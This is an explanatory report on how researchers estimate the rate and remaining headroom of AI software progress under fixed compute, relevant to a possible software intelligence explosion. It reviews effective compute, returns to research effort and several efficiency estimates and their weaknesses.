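# Measuring how far software progress alone can take self-improving AI

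## What would it mean to measure how far software alone can take AI?

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period of self-sustaining, accelerating progress in artificial intelligence (AI), in which AI systems keep improving their own software while the stock of computer chips stays fixed. Progress could be very fast because it would not have to wait for new chip designs or factories. How far it would go depends on how much the software can improve before it reaches a limit, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers instead use indirect measurements, such as trends in the computing needed to train a model and speed contests on a fixed set of chips. These all measure past gains, and most of the difficulty is in using them to estimate how much improvement remains.

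### Compute and software

AI developers can make a better model by using more compute, which means doing more arithmetic on more or faster chips. They can also improve the software, which covers the model's internal design, the training method, the training data and the tools around the finished model. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives GPT-3 as an example of progress from compute. GPT-3 was basically a scaled-up GPT-2, yet it could write working code, while GPT-2 produced mostly nonsense. ChatGPT is an example of progress from software, since OpenAI made it by modifying an existing model, GPT-3.5, to hold a useful conversation.

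Three uses of compute matter here. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Inference compute is used to run the trained model for customers or the company's own researchers. Experiment compute is used to test research ideas before a final training run.

Experiments take a larger share of AI companies' compute spending than people often assume. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, basic research and other development work. Final runs took about 23% of this spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their figures when they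 listed on the stock market. Experiments tend to keep chips less busy than final runs do, so the imbalance is probably smaller when measured in computing operations rather than money.

More recent figures are less detailed. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. The outlet's estimate for the rest combines training, research and the company's internal use of its own models.

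"Fixed compute" means three budgets that share one fixed pool of chips. If a company uses more of those chips to run automated researchers, it has fewer left for the researchers' experiments.

### Software progress and effective compute

On a graph with training compute on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis, the line for any given software rises to the right because more compute produces more capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, describes software progress as a shift of this line to the left. After an improvement such as better filtering of the training data, a developer can reach the same capability with less compute, or greater capability with the same compute.

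Effective compute measures the shift. It is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from software since some reference date. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, and a researcher then finds a method that reaches the same capability with 10²⁴, a tenfold gain in efficiency. If the company now uses 10²⁵ FLOP with the new method, it gets a model that the old method would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to produce. Its effective compute has risen tenfold, or by one order of magnitude (OOM), without any new chips. These gains multiply, so a further method that halves the compute requirement would bring the total to a factor of 20, about 1.3 OOMs.

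*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines efficiency, *A*, as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Effective compute is *A* × *T*, where *T* is training compute. In the paper's simple illustration, the time needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which would mean that *A* grew 700-fold, or by nearly three orders of magnitude.

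Software progress doesn't always fit this picture, and one exception matters for estimating how much room is left. Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. On the graph, that looks like an enormous leftward shift, but the teacher had to be trained first. If the largest model anyone has trained used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation lets developers copy its capabilities with less compute but doesn't improve what they can get from 10²⁵ FLOP. The line also doesn't always shift by the same amount along its length. Some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning that the efficiency gain grows with the amount of training compute, so a single figure for the gain is meaningless unless the scale is specified.

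### AI that improves its own software

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses people in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces this idea from Good through Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom to recent economic models. Yudkowsky called it recursive self-improvement, a term that now has several meanings. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that some people apply it to any feedback from a model's capabilities to its improvement, while others apply it only to faster-than-exponential growth or to full autonomy.

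Good's "unquestionably" was too strong. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or some other input to research runs short. Sceptics have usually named chips as that input, which is why there is interest in a version of the loop that needs no new chips. In the scenario that Forethought examines, AI systems take over all AI research and find better software. The same chips can then run more copies of those systems, or more capable ones, which look for the next improvement. GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026, also holds human labour fixed. This separates the software loop from slower economic ones, in which better AI earns more money, which buys more chips. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, treat the software loop as the classic case.

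Parts of the self-improvement loop already run, with people still involved. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how staff first wrote all the code themselves, then used snippets from chatbots, and now use agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. The company places "closing the loop", when agents can build and train models, at an unspecified future date.

Whether a closed loop speeds up or slows down depends on whether the number of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty of further improvements. Forethought shows this with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the ideas in two papers double the software's efficiency, so that the same chips can run two researchers. The first doubling therefore takes two months. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the one before (2, then 6, then 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and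 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each needs only one and a half times as many, the second doubling takes 1.5 months and the third a little over one, and within the model the number of doublings becomes infinite at eight months. If the number of papers needed exactly doubles each time, the pace stays constant. Researchers summarise this with the returns to research effort, or *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. The loop accelerates when *r* is above 1.

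An observer who saw only the first two months could not tell the two cases apart. The infinite progress at month eight is an artefact of the toy model, which has no ceiling. As Forethought acknowledges, physical limits would eventually slow progress, and how far those limits lie above the first fully automated systems is extremely uncertain.

### Rate, acceleration and headroom

The rate of software progress is the factor by which software raises effective compute in a year. Acceleration is a rise in that rate. Headroom is the factor by which software could still raise effective compute before reaching its ceiling. People often infer one of these from another, but the inference is rarely valid.

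Take two imaginary worlds in which software made AI ten times more efficient last year, and ten times the year before.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Software progress last year | 10× (1 OOM) | 10× (1 OOM) |
| Headroom | 100× (2 OOMs) | 1,000,000× (6 OOMs) |
| Time to the ceiling at last year's rate | 2 years | 6 years |
| Time to the ceiling at five times that rate | about 5 months | about 14 months |

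Every measurement anyone could have made up to today is the same in World A and World B. But software alone takes AI in World A as far as a hundredfold increase in chips would have, and AI in World B as far as a millionfold increase.

Progress may well slow as software nears its ceiling, but research effort has also been growing, which can hide the slowdown and leave us without a warning. If the next doubling is twice as hard to find and twice as many researchers are looking for it, the measured rate of progress stays the same.

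Acceleration is also a poor guide to how much improvement remains. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. If kernels run at 50% efficiency, they can improve by at most a factor of two, however quickly AI agents have been improving them lately. Other algorithms have already improved by several orders of magnitude and may still have a long way to go. An AI that is good at tuning the parts with little room left to improve could produce what they call a growth spurt, a real acceleration that stops once those parts reach their limits.

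Software progress can be substantial even without acceleration. In one of Forethought's examples, the first doubling of AI software's capacity takes a month and each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last. This is a fizzle by definition, but capacity still grows about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

These distinctions mattered in the argument over a METR report of November 2026. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, quotes its central finding, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes two more, that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration and that AI may account for roughly 80% of it. Taken at face value, these findings are evidence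 of acceleration and fit both World A and World B, though some readers took them as a sign that an intelligence explosion was close.

Even the rate of efficiency progress is poorly known. In Karthik Tadepalli's simulations for GovAI, a software intelligence explosion occurred in 49% of cases. Uncertainty about this rate accounted for 45% of the uncertainty over whether one occurs, more than any other input.

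### What an ideal indicator would need

A good indicator would hold compute fixed. Otherwise the analyst has to separate the effects of better software from those of extra chips, and the indicator includes gains that appear only at larger scale, which a company with no new chips could not have made.

It would also use a fixed capability target, so that models from 2023 and 2026 are given the same test. The target has to reflect real ability, because developers can tune a model to a benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks) without making it much better at anything else.

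The third requirement is a record of the research effort behind each gain. A tenfold improvement is much more promising if the research staff stayed constant than if it tripled. Without this record, a steady trend could mean either that ideas are as easy to find as ever or that each one takes more and more effort.

Finally, the scale must not saturate. A benchmark stops measuring progress once models answer nearly everything correctly, and Epoch AI finds that benchmarks saturate too quickly to show long-run trends. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the need for a fixed target, since a target low enough for old models to reach soon becomes trivial for new ones. Measuring the compute needed to reach the target solves part of the problem, because that number can keep falling after every model passes. It then tracks how little compute an old capability needs, which may differ from how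 hard the next one is to reach.

An indicator with all these properties would still not reveal the ceiling. It would show whether each further OOM of efficiency costs more effort than the one before, and by how much, which is about as close to evidence of a ceiling as a record of past progress can come. The existing families of indicators each fall short of it:

- Trends in the compute needed for a fixed capability lack fixed compute, because the industry's stock of chips grew over the same years, and they leave out research effort.
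- Speed contests on fixed hardware lack a full record of the effort that went into each improvement, and their targets are small models.
- Benchmark gains net of compute lack fixed compute, which analysts have to estimate and subtract, and often a fixed target.
- Estimates of the returns to research effort lack a good measure of effort: headcounts stand in for researchers, and Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on what companies spend on inference for research.
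- Estimates of the ultimate ceiling lack a target that anyone has reached, so they rest on theory and analogy.

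## How fast is the compute needed for a given capability falling?

The most direct way to track software progress is to measure how the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability changes over time. If the requirement falls to a third in a year, the rate of progress is 3× a year. Central estimates for language models mostly lie between 3× and 20× a year. Software progress would cut the requirement tenfold in a little over two years at the low end of that range and in about nine months at the high end. The uncertainty around each estimate is wider than this range.

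### Two ways to estimate the trend

Epoch AI calls the simpler method "lines on a graph". The analyst picks a capability level, lists the models that reached it in order of release, and keeps each one that used less training compute than every model before it. Plotted by date, with compute on a logarithmic scale, these models form a descending line whose slope is the rate of progress.

Two models are enough for a rough estimate. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, gives a suitable pair in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), both from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and took roughly a tenth of the training compute, but the two score very close to each other before the final stages of training. The compute requirement therefore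 fell about tenfold in 7.5 months. A year holds 1.6 such periods, and 10 to the power of 1.6 is about 40, so the requirement fell at a rate of about 40× a year, halving roughly every two and a quarter months.

The same calculation can give absurd results when two models are released close together. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to more than 200 million times a year, and nobody thinks software improved that fast. The two companies differed in how efficiently they trained their models, and extrapolating that difference from one month to a year produced the absurd rate. Fitting a trend to more models reduces this kind of error but doesn't eliminate it.

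The other method fits an equation that links capability, compute and time across many models. In a simple version, a model's capability score *C* depends on its training compute *F* through *C* = *k* log *F* + *b*. The slope *k* is the gain in capability per unit increase in log *F*, and *b* represents the quality of the software. If *k* is 0.17 and *b* rises by 0.3 in a year, that year's software progress raises capability as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.3/0.17), or about 6.

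In this method, software progress is whatever improvement compute doesn't explain. Cunningham and colleagues compare it to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that economists can't attribute to added labour or capital. An error in estimating compute's contribution therefore causes an error in the estimate of software progress. Because *k* appears in an exponent, even a modest error in *k* can change that estimate severalfold.

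### Early estimates

The first well-known measurement was for image recognition. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) measured the compute needed to match the performance of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 that compute had fallen by 97.7%, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). That is roughly a 44-fold gain in seven years, or 1.7× a year. Hernandez and Brown also said in advance that gains of only about 2× every five years would be a meaningful sign that algorithmic progress had slowed.

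Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) also studied image classification and found a faster rate. GovAI reports their result as the compute requirement halving every 9 months (95% interval: 4 to 25 months), which means it falls by a factor of about 2.5 a year (1.4 to 8).

The figure that most later work inherited comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and measured capability by loss, which is the model's error when it predicts text. Their equation, as Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, sets it out, has this form (with some letters changed):

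*L* = *E* + *a*/(*q*₁*N*)ᵅ + *c*/(*q*₂*D*)ᵝ

Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values), and *D* is the amount of training data. *E* is the error that no model can remove. The exponents α and β determine how quickly the loss falls as the model and its data grow. The effect of software is represented by *q*₁ and *q*₂, which describe how efficiently a model uses its parameters and data. The study assumed that both efficiencies grow exponentially with the calendar year. A year of software progress then lowers the loss as much as a certain percentage of extra parameters and data would, and that percentage is the rate of progress.

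By the study's estimate, the compute needed for a given capability halved every 8.4 months, a rate usually rounded to 3× a year. The original 95% interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3× to 1.8× a year. Epoch AI now reports a wider interval of 1.5× to 64× a year, from a later calculation with updated data. The study covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or to reason at length before it answers.

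### Estimates since 2025

Scher used the line method on models from 2023 to 2025 to get a figure that included post-training. He measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten common benchmarks, and drew a separate line for each of twelve score levels. On the median line, the compute needed falls by 16× a year. His own weighted average of the lines is 57× a year, rounded to 60× in the title. According to MIRI's summary, his overall judgement is 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

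The median estimate of 16× a year deserves more trust than the headline weighted average of 57×. Each of the twelve lines is based on only two to eight models, and their slopes range from 2× a year at a score of 50 to almost 30,000× at a score of 45. Without the steepest line, the weighted average drops to about 25×. Scher tested for outliers by removing Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, which a critic thought were driving the result. The weighted average fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. Scher and the critic also disagreed less than it seemed. For the year to September 2026, Scher forecast that the compute needed for a fixed score would fall by about 20×, and the critic forecast about 13×.

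Scher says he measures "catch-up", meaning how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls once somebody has reached it. A software intelligence explosion depends instead on frontier progress, meaning how much more capable the best models could become with the same compute. Catch-up can be faster than frontier progress because followers know the goal is possible and can train on the leader's outputs. It can be slower if the most advanced developers depend on better algorithms more than followers do.

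Another obstacle is that no single benchmark lasts long enough to compare old models with new ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and their solution became the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method is similar to comparing pupils who sat different exams. If enough pupils sat both an easy and a hard exam, their results show how much harder the second one is, and every pupil can be placed on one scale.

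The index gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope α, and predicts the model's score on the benchmark as

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how sharply scores climb on either side of that point. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the actual results, which in the paper were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Every model needed results on at least four of them.

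The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues fixed both using WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, by setting its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. GPT-4's capability is then 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65, for which the curve predicts WinoGrande scores of about 83% and 93%. On a much harder benchmark, the same gap in capability could be the difference between failure and success. The public index rescales these values to larger numbers and adds new results as they arrive. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166, two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

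These scores are calculated without using compute or time, so an analyst can compare them with both afterwards. Ho and colleagues did this with the equation *C* = *k* log *F* + *b*, where *C* is a model's score and *F* is its compute. To estimate *k*, they compared models within each of three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in a family share algorithms and data and differ mainly in size, so differences in their scores reflect compute. The average *k* was 0.168. Using that value, they found that *b* for the leading models rose by 0.297 a year. This implies software progress of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year.

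That figure depends heavily on the choice of family. The slope from Llama 2 gives 4× a year and the slope from Llama 3.1 gives 20×. Together, the 95% intervals for the three families run from 1×, which means no progress, to 50×. (Epoch AI's later summary gives the range as 2× to 50×.) The paper also tries other methods on the same data, and their estimates differ by more than a factor of seven.

| Estimate | Method | Yearly gain in training efficiency | Interval or range |
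|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | Equation, pre-training only | 3× | 1.5–64× (95%) |
| Scher | Lines | 16× median, 20× overall judgement | 2–200× (80%) |
| Ho and colleagues, main result | Equation, *k* from three model families | 6× | 1–50× |
| Same paper | Equation, *k* from all models | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× (95%) |
| Same paper | Lines | 10× median | 2–400× |
| Same paper | Regression on compute and date | 20× | 7–40× (95%) |
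| Epoch AI, February 2026 | Judgement | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

The last row comes from an essay by Anson Ho, who also led the 2024 and 2025 papers. After reviewing the available estimates, he gave a best guess of 10× a year, counting all training compute, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. He says the guess might change from one day to the next. He bases his case for fast progress partly on results from different methods, which are all consistent with it, and partly on individual comparisons. For instance, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. That comparison alone implies progress of 2× to 5× a year.

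The agreement among these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because three of the sources in the table share a lead author and Scher took his compute figures from Epoch AI's database. An error in that database would affect nearly all of the estimates.

Newer work mostly reuses these numbers. *From AGI to ASI* (June 2026) cites an estimate of about 6× a year but uses 3× in its own projection to be conservative. *The Closing Window* (August 2026) gives a range of 3× to 60×. In October, GovAI pooled four older studies into a rate of about 2.5× a year. It gave half of the weight to a study of running costs and a sixth each to the 2022 study, the 2024 study, and an estimate that leaves out scale-dependent gains. That last estimate is by far the lowest of the four. None of the underlying datasets includes a model released in 2026, so these trends wouldn't show whether software progress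 sped up this year.

### Training costs and running costs

Software progress can reduce the compute needed to train a model without reducing the compute needed to run it, and vice versa. Alibaba's newer Qwen model took a tenth as much compute to train as its predecessor, but Scher notes that it costs more to use. The price per token (a word or part of a word) is similar, but the newer model generates many more tokens while reasoning.

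Developers can also reduce the compute needed to run a model by training a small model for much longer than would be efficient for training alone. GovAI cites an estimate that one to two orders of magnitude of extra training compute can save about one order of magnitude of inference compute. A fall in inference compute may therefore reflect more training compute rather than better software.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used prices to study how quickly the inference compute needed for a given benchmark score is falling, because companies rarely publish that compute. For each model, they multiplied the number of tokens it used on a benchmark by the price per token between April 2024 and November 2025. They then estimated how fast the cost of a given score had fallen. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the cost fell by a factor of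 5.3 a year.

Prices can also fall because competition lowers profit margins or because chips improve. To limit the effect of competition, the researchers looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so sellers have little room for a markup. Prices for these models fell 4.6× a year. To remove the effect of better chips, the researchers divided by the yearly fall in the cost of computing hardware, which they put at 30%. This left a decline of 3.22× a year, with a 90% interval of 1.54× to 6.75×. The figure for a set of competition mathematics problems was almost the same, at 3.28×.

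These results cover only the models that offered the best value. Gundlach and colleagues dropped any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, which left 35 price points for the GPQA Diamond estimate. Including all open-weight models lowers the estimate from 3.22× to 0.85×, meaning that the cost of a given score rose slightly, though the interval also allows a modest fall. The researchers argue that many developers were aiming for other things, such as speed or abilities the benchmark doesn't test. That is a fair reason to prefer the restricted sample for measuring what software makes possible. But the well-known figure of about 3× applies only to the best-value models, and the typical model may have improved far less.

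The rate of decline also depends on the level of capability. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of a given score fell by 31× a year among the highest-scoring models, before any adjustment for hardware, and by 1.7× among the lowest-scoring. Meanwhile, the cost of running the best model at the time rose by 3× to 18× a year, because the leading models grew larger and reasoned for longer.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes makes fun of the idea that the 3× for inference confirms the 3× for training. He lists three similar figures, including a guess of about 4× a year from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and argues that they describe entirely different things. He thinks the gains in inference are real and come mostly from distillation.

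In a software intelligence explosion, training efficiency affects how capable the automated researchers are, and inference efficiency affects how many of them can run at once. GovAI gives inference efficiency the most weight for this reason.

### How reliable are the training estimates?

The most obvious weakness is the shortage of data. The Rosetta Stone paper estimates the slope in its main result from just twelve models, four in each family. Many leading developers don't disclose training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it or leave the model out. Scher's dataset lacks a good compute figure for OpenAI's o1, which probably reached Grok 3's level first and may have used less compute. If so, the line for that capability level starts too high and falls too steeply.

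Errors in the compute figures also bias the line method. Each line follows the model that used the least compute at each date, so a model whose compute is underestimated is likely to end up on the line, while one whose compute is overestimated usually does not end up there. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave rates such as 200× a year because a couple of models had wrong entries in the database. He corrected the errors he found.

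Developers increasingly train for the kinds of tasks that appear on popular benchmarks, and a 2023 model could not have been trained for a test written in 2025. This makes newer models look more efficient than they are at other tasks. Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing benchmarks whose results the major developers publish with benchmarks they ignore. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, which is less than three months of progress at the frontier's usual pace and could easily be chance. This is mildly reassuring about gaming of particular benchmarks, but it can't rule out that models have improved more on benchmarks in general than on ordinary work.

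Missing data on post-training probably pushes the estimates in the same direction. The compute figures mostly cover pre-training, but the scores also reflect the gains from post-training, so a developer who moves compute from pre-training to post-training will appear to have made a large gain in efficiency. Scher thinks post-training took less than 10% as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of his models, so the error should be small for them, but he names Grok 4 as an exception. The problem grows as developers use more compute to teach models to reason. Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer, which isn't counted in training compute.

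Whitfill's objection is more serious, because more observations of the same kind wouldn't fix the problem. The 2024 study assumes that all developers have equally good software in any given year. In reality, some have better software than others, and developers choose how much compute and training data to use partly based on how good their software is. Suppose companies with worse software compensate by using more training data. Their models will be mediocre despite the extra data, so an analyst who assumes equal software will conclude that data does little for capability and will attribute too much of the improvement over the years to software. If the companies with the best software also use the most data, the estimate of software progress will instead be too low.

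The bias can be large in either direction. In Whitfill's simulations, where true progress was 45% a year, the estimate was 93% when the correlation between data and software quality was −0.5, and 16.5% when it was +0.5.

His evidence on which case applies comes from the exponent β, which describes how much extra data helps. Controlled experiments that keep the algorithms the same give a value of about 0.37, while the 2024 study found about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to β, so a β nine times too small would make the rate nine times too large.

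The factor of nine applies to the exponential growth rate, not to the 3× multiplier itself. Growth of 3× a year is a continuous rate of about 1.1. A ninth of that is 0.12, which corresponds to 1.13× a year. Over five years that compounds to about 1.8×, slightly below the pace that Hernandez and Brown had said would indicate a slowdown. If Whitfill's figure were right, the best-known evidence of rapid software progress in language models would be consistent with very little progress.

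That is probably too pessimistic. Whitfill calls the calculation a first pass and notes that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. The original study attributes the gap to the scale of the models in its dataset. The Rosetta Stone paper offers a partial check. Its main method estimates the effect of compute from families of models with the same software, so that step doesn't have to assume equal software across developers. This method finds 6× a year, while an ordinary regression on compute and date, which does make the assumption, finds 20×. The difference is in the direction Whitfill suspected, but as a growth rate the second result is only about 1.7 times the first, far below the factor of nine, and some of the difference may come from the choice of models.

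Experiments could measure this rate better than more statistical studies, because a researcher can change the software while holding everything else constant. In one early attempt, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach used records from a contest in which entrants try to train a small language model quickly. The gains were around 1.6× a year with data and model size fixed, which is lower than most observational estimates.

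## How much of the measured gain would remain if compute stopped growing?

The trends in the previous section all come from years when developers were rapidly adding chips. Some software improvements help more in larger training runs, so part of the measured software progress may have come from the growth in compute. The most detailed experiments suggest that this part is large, but they mostly leave out training data, and better data may account for much of the remaining gain. Both findings come from models far smaller than those in commercial use.

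### Parallel shifts and steeper curves

On a graph of capability against training compute, with compute on a log scale, an improvement that helps equally at every scale shifts the line left without changing its slope. A scale-dependent improvement can make the line steeper, so the old and new lines are close together at small scale and spread apart as compute grows.

Suppose a new method needs half as much compute as the old one at 10²⁰ FLOP, and its advantage doubles with each tenfold increase in scale, reaching 8× at 10²² FLOP and 16× at 10²³ FLOP. If a company adopts the method and then only buys more chips, an analyst who compares each new model with the old method will record steady software progress, even though the software hasn't changed. If the company's compute stops growing at 10²² FLOP, the advantage stays at 8× and the apparent progress ends.

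The company keeps that 8×. If someone invents another steepening method after the freeze, the company immediately gets the method's full advantage at 10²² FLOP. But a freeze stops old inventions from becoming more valuable, so it is useful to ask how much of the past trends came from that kind of growth.

### Tracing the gain to particular inventions

The 2024 study of language models implied that training had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions were responsible.

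The first experiments used a tiny language model of 3.6 million parameters. Each swapped one modern component for its predecessor and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The largest gain, 1.87×, came from moving normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, earlier in each layer. A newer optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) gave 1.67×, and a newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44×. Changing the learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference.

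Multiplying such figures together overstates the total. When the researchers reverted four components at once, the difference in efficiency was 1.33×, not the 3.55× they would have predicted by multiplying the separate results. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than in a Model T because the other parts weren't designed for it. Everything they tested came to less than 10× in total, and they judged, based on other papers, that the inventions they didn't test added less than another 10×. The combined gain is therefore under 100×, far less than 22,000×.

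Most of the missing gain appeared in experiments that varied the amount of compute. These compared the Transformer, the 2017 network design behind nearly all of today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

The fitted curves show why the gap widens. For each design, the loss follows

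*L* = 1.9 + *A*/*C*ᵅ

where *C* is training compute, 1.9 is the error that no model can remove, and α determines how quickly the rest shrinks. The exponent α is 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match a Transformer's loss, an LSTM needs compute that grows as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. Each tenfold increase for the Transformer therefore requires a 24-fold increase for the LSTM, and the Transformer's advantage grows about 2.4×.

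The other scale-dependent change was a correction to how developers divided their compute between model size and training data. The Kaplan rule, published by OpenAI researchers in 2020, put most of any extra compute into larger models. In 2022, DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla model showed that model size and training data should grow about equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that switching rules made little difference at 10²⁰ FLOP but gave a gain of nearly 10× at 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

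They then projected all of this to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which they took as the frontier in 2025. Training there was 21,400 times as efficient as it would have been with an LSTM. The Transformer contributed 846× and the Chinchilla correction nearly 10×, which together make up 91% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. For 2012 to 2023, a period that ends at a smaller scale, the total was 6,930×, or 2.23× a year. A revised version of the paper, from November 2026, changes several of these numbers:

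| | Earlier version | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer's advantage, small scale | 6.3× | 7.9× |
| Transformer's advantage, larger scale | 26× | 29× |
| Total gain, 2012–2023 | 6,930× | 3,360× |
| Gain per year | 2.23× | about 2.1× |
| Share from the two scale-dependent changes (logarithmic) | 89% | 88% |

The yearly rate barely changes, but the unexplained part roughly doubles. The earlier total fell short of 22,000× by a factor of about 3, and the new total falls short by a factor of about 6.5.

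Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the earlier figures to estimate that if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP from 2017 to 2025, efficiency would have risen 155× instead of 21,400×. It would have doubled about every 13 months rather than every 7. Even the 155× is likely to overstate future gains, because nearly all of it comes from one change, the switch to the Transformer. Dividing the 21,400× by the contributions of the two big changes leaves only about 2.5× for everything else in the calculation, or roughly 12% a year over eight years.

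The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern models that differ only in compute, which grows at the industry's historical pace. The models' efficiency rises by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but doesn't rise at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. Measured progress against an old model can therefore be fast for years even if there is no progress against the current one.

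### How much weight can the extrapolation bear?

The LSTM experiments stop below 10¹⁷ FLOP, but the conclusions are about models trained with 10²² or 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation over five or six orders of magnitude heroic. The curves fit the measured points very well, but a good fit over a short range doesn't show that the curves continue beyond it.

In the revised paper, Gundlach and colleagues test what happens if the difference between the two exponents is 25% larger or smaller. When they keep the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP and change only the slope beyond it, the total gain from 2012 to 2023 ranges from 485× to 35,860×. A cruder test, which also shifts the curves within the measured range, gives 17× to 2.16 million×. The total is therefore close to unknown, but the yearly rate varies less, from about 1.8× to 2.6× in the first test. The two scale-dependent changes still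 account for most of the gain in every variant.

A bigger worry is that the comparison may understate how well LSTMs can perform. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap at large scale. Similarly, SGD, an older optimiser, long seemed inherently bad for Transformers until researchers found that using very small batches of data removed most of its disadvantage.

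At an intermediate scale, the compute used in 2017, the revised curves put the Transformer's advantage at about 77×. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) estimated the advantage separately from the translation results in the original Transformer paper, which allows a rough check. One Transformer matched the best earlier English-to-French system with about a twentieth of the compute, and a larger one matched an ensemble with about a fiftieth. The comparison is loose because some of the rivals weren't LSTMs, but it suggests that the extrapolation is too high at that point by a factor of perhaps two to four and isn't wildly wrong.

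Some possible errors in the analysis would mean that scale matters even more. Gundlach and colleagues assign a constant gain of 2× to mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. Forethought cites later studies in which the gain grows with compute, reaching 7× at 10²² FLOP in one and 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP in another. There is good evidence that the Transformer steepened the curve, but only weak evidence for any particular figure at the frontier.

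### Josephson's classification

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) calls an advance compute-independent if it helps small models and still helps large ones. A compute-dependent advance helps large models but does little for small ones, or even harms them.

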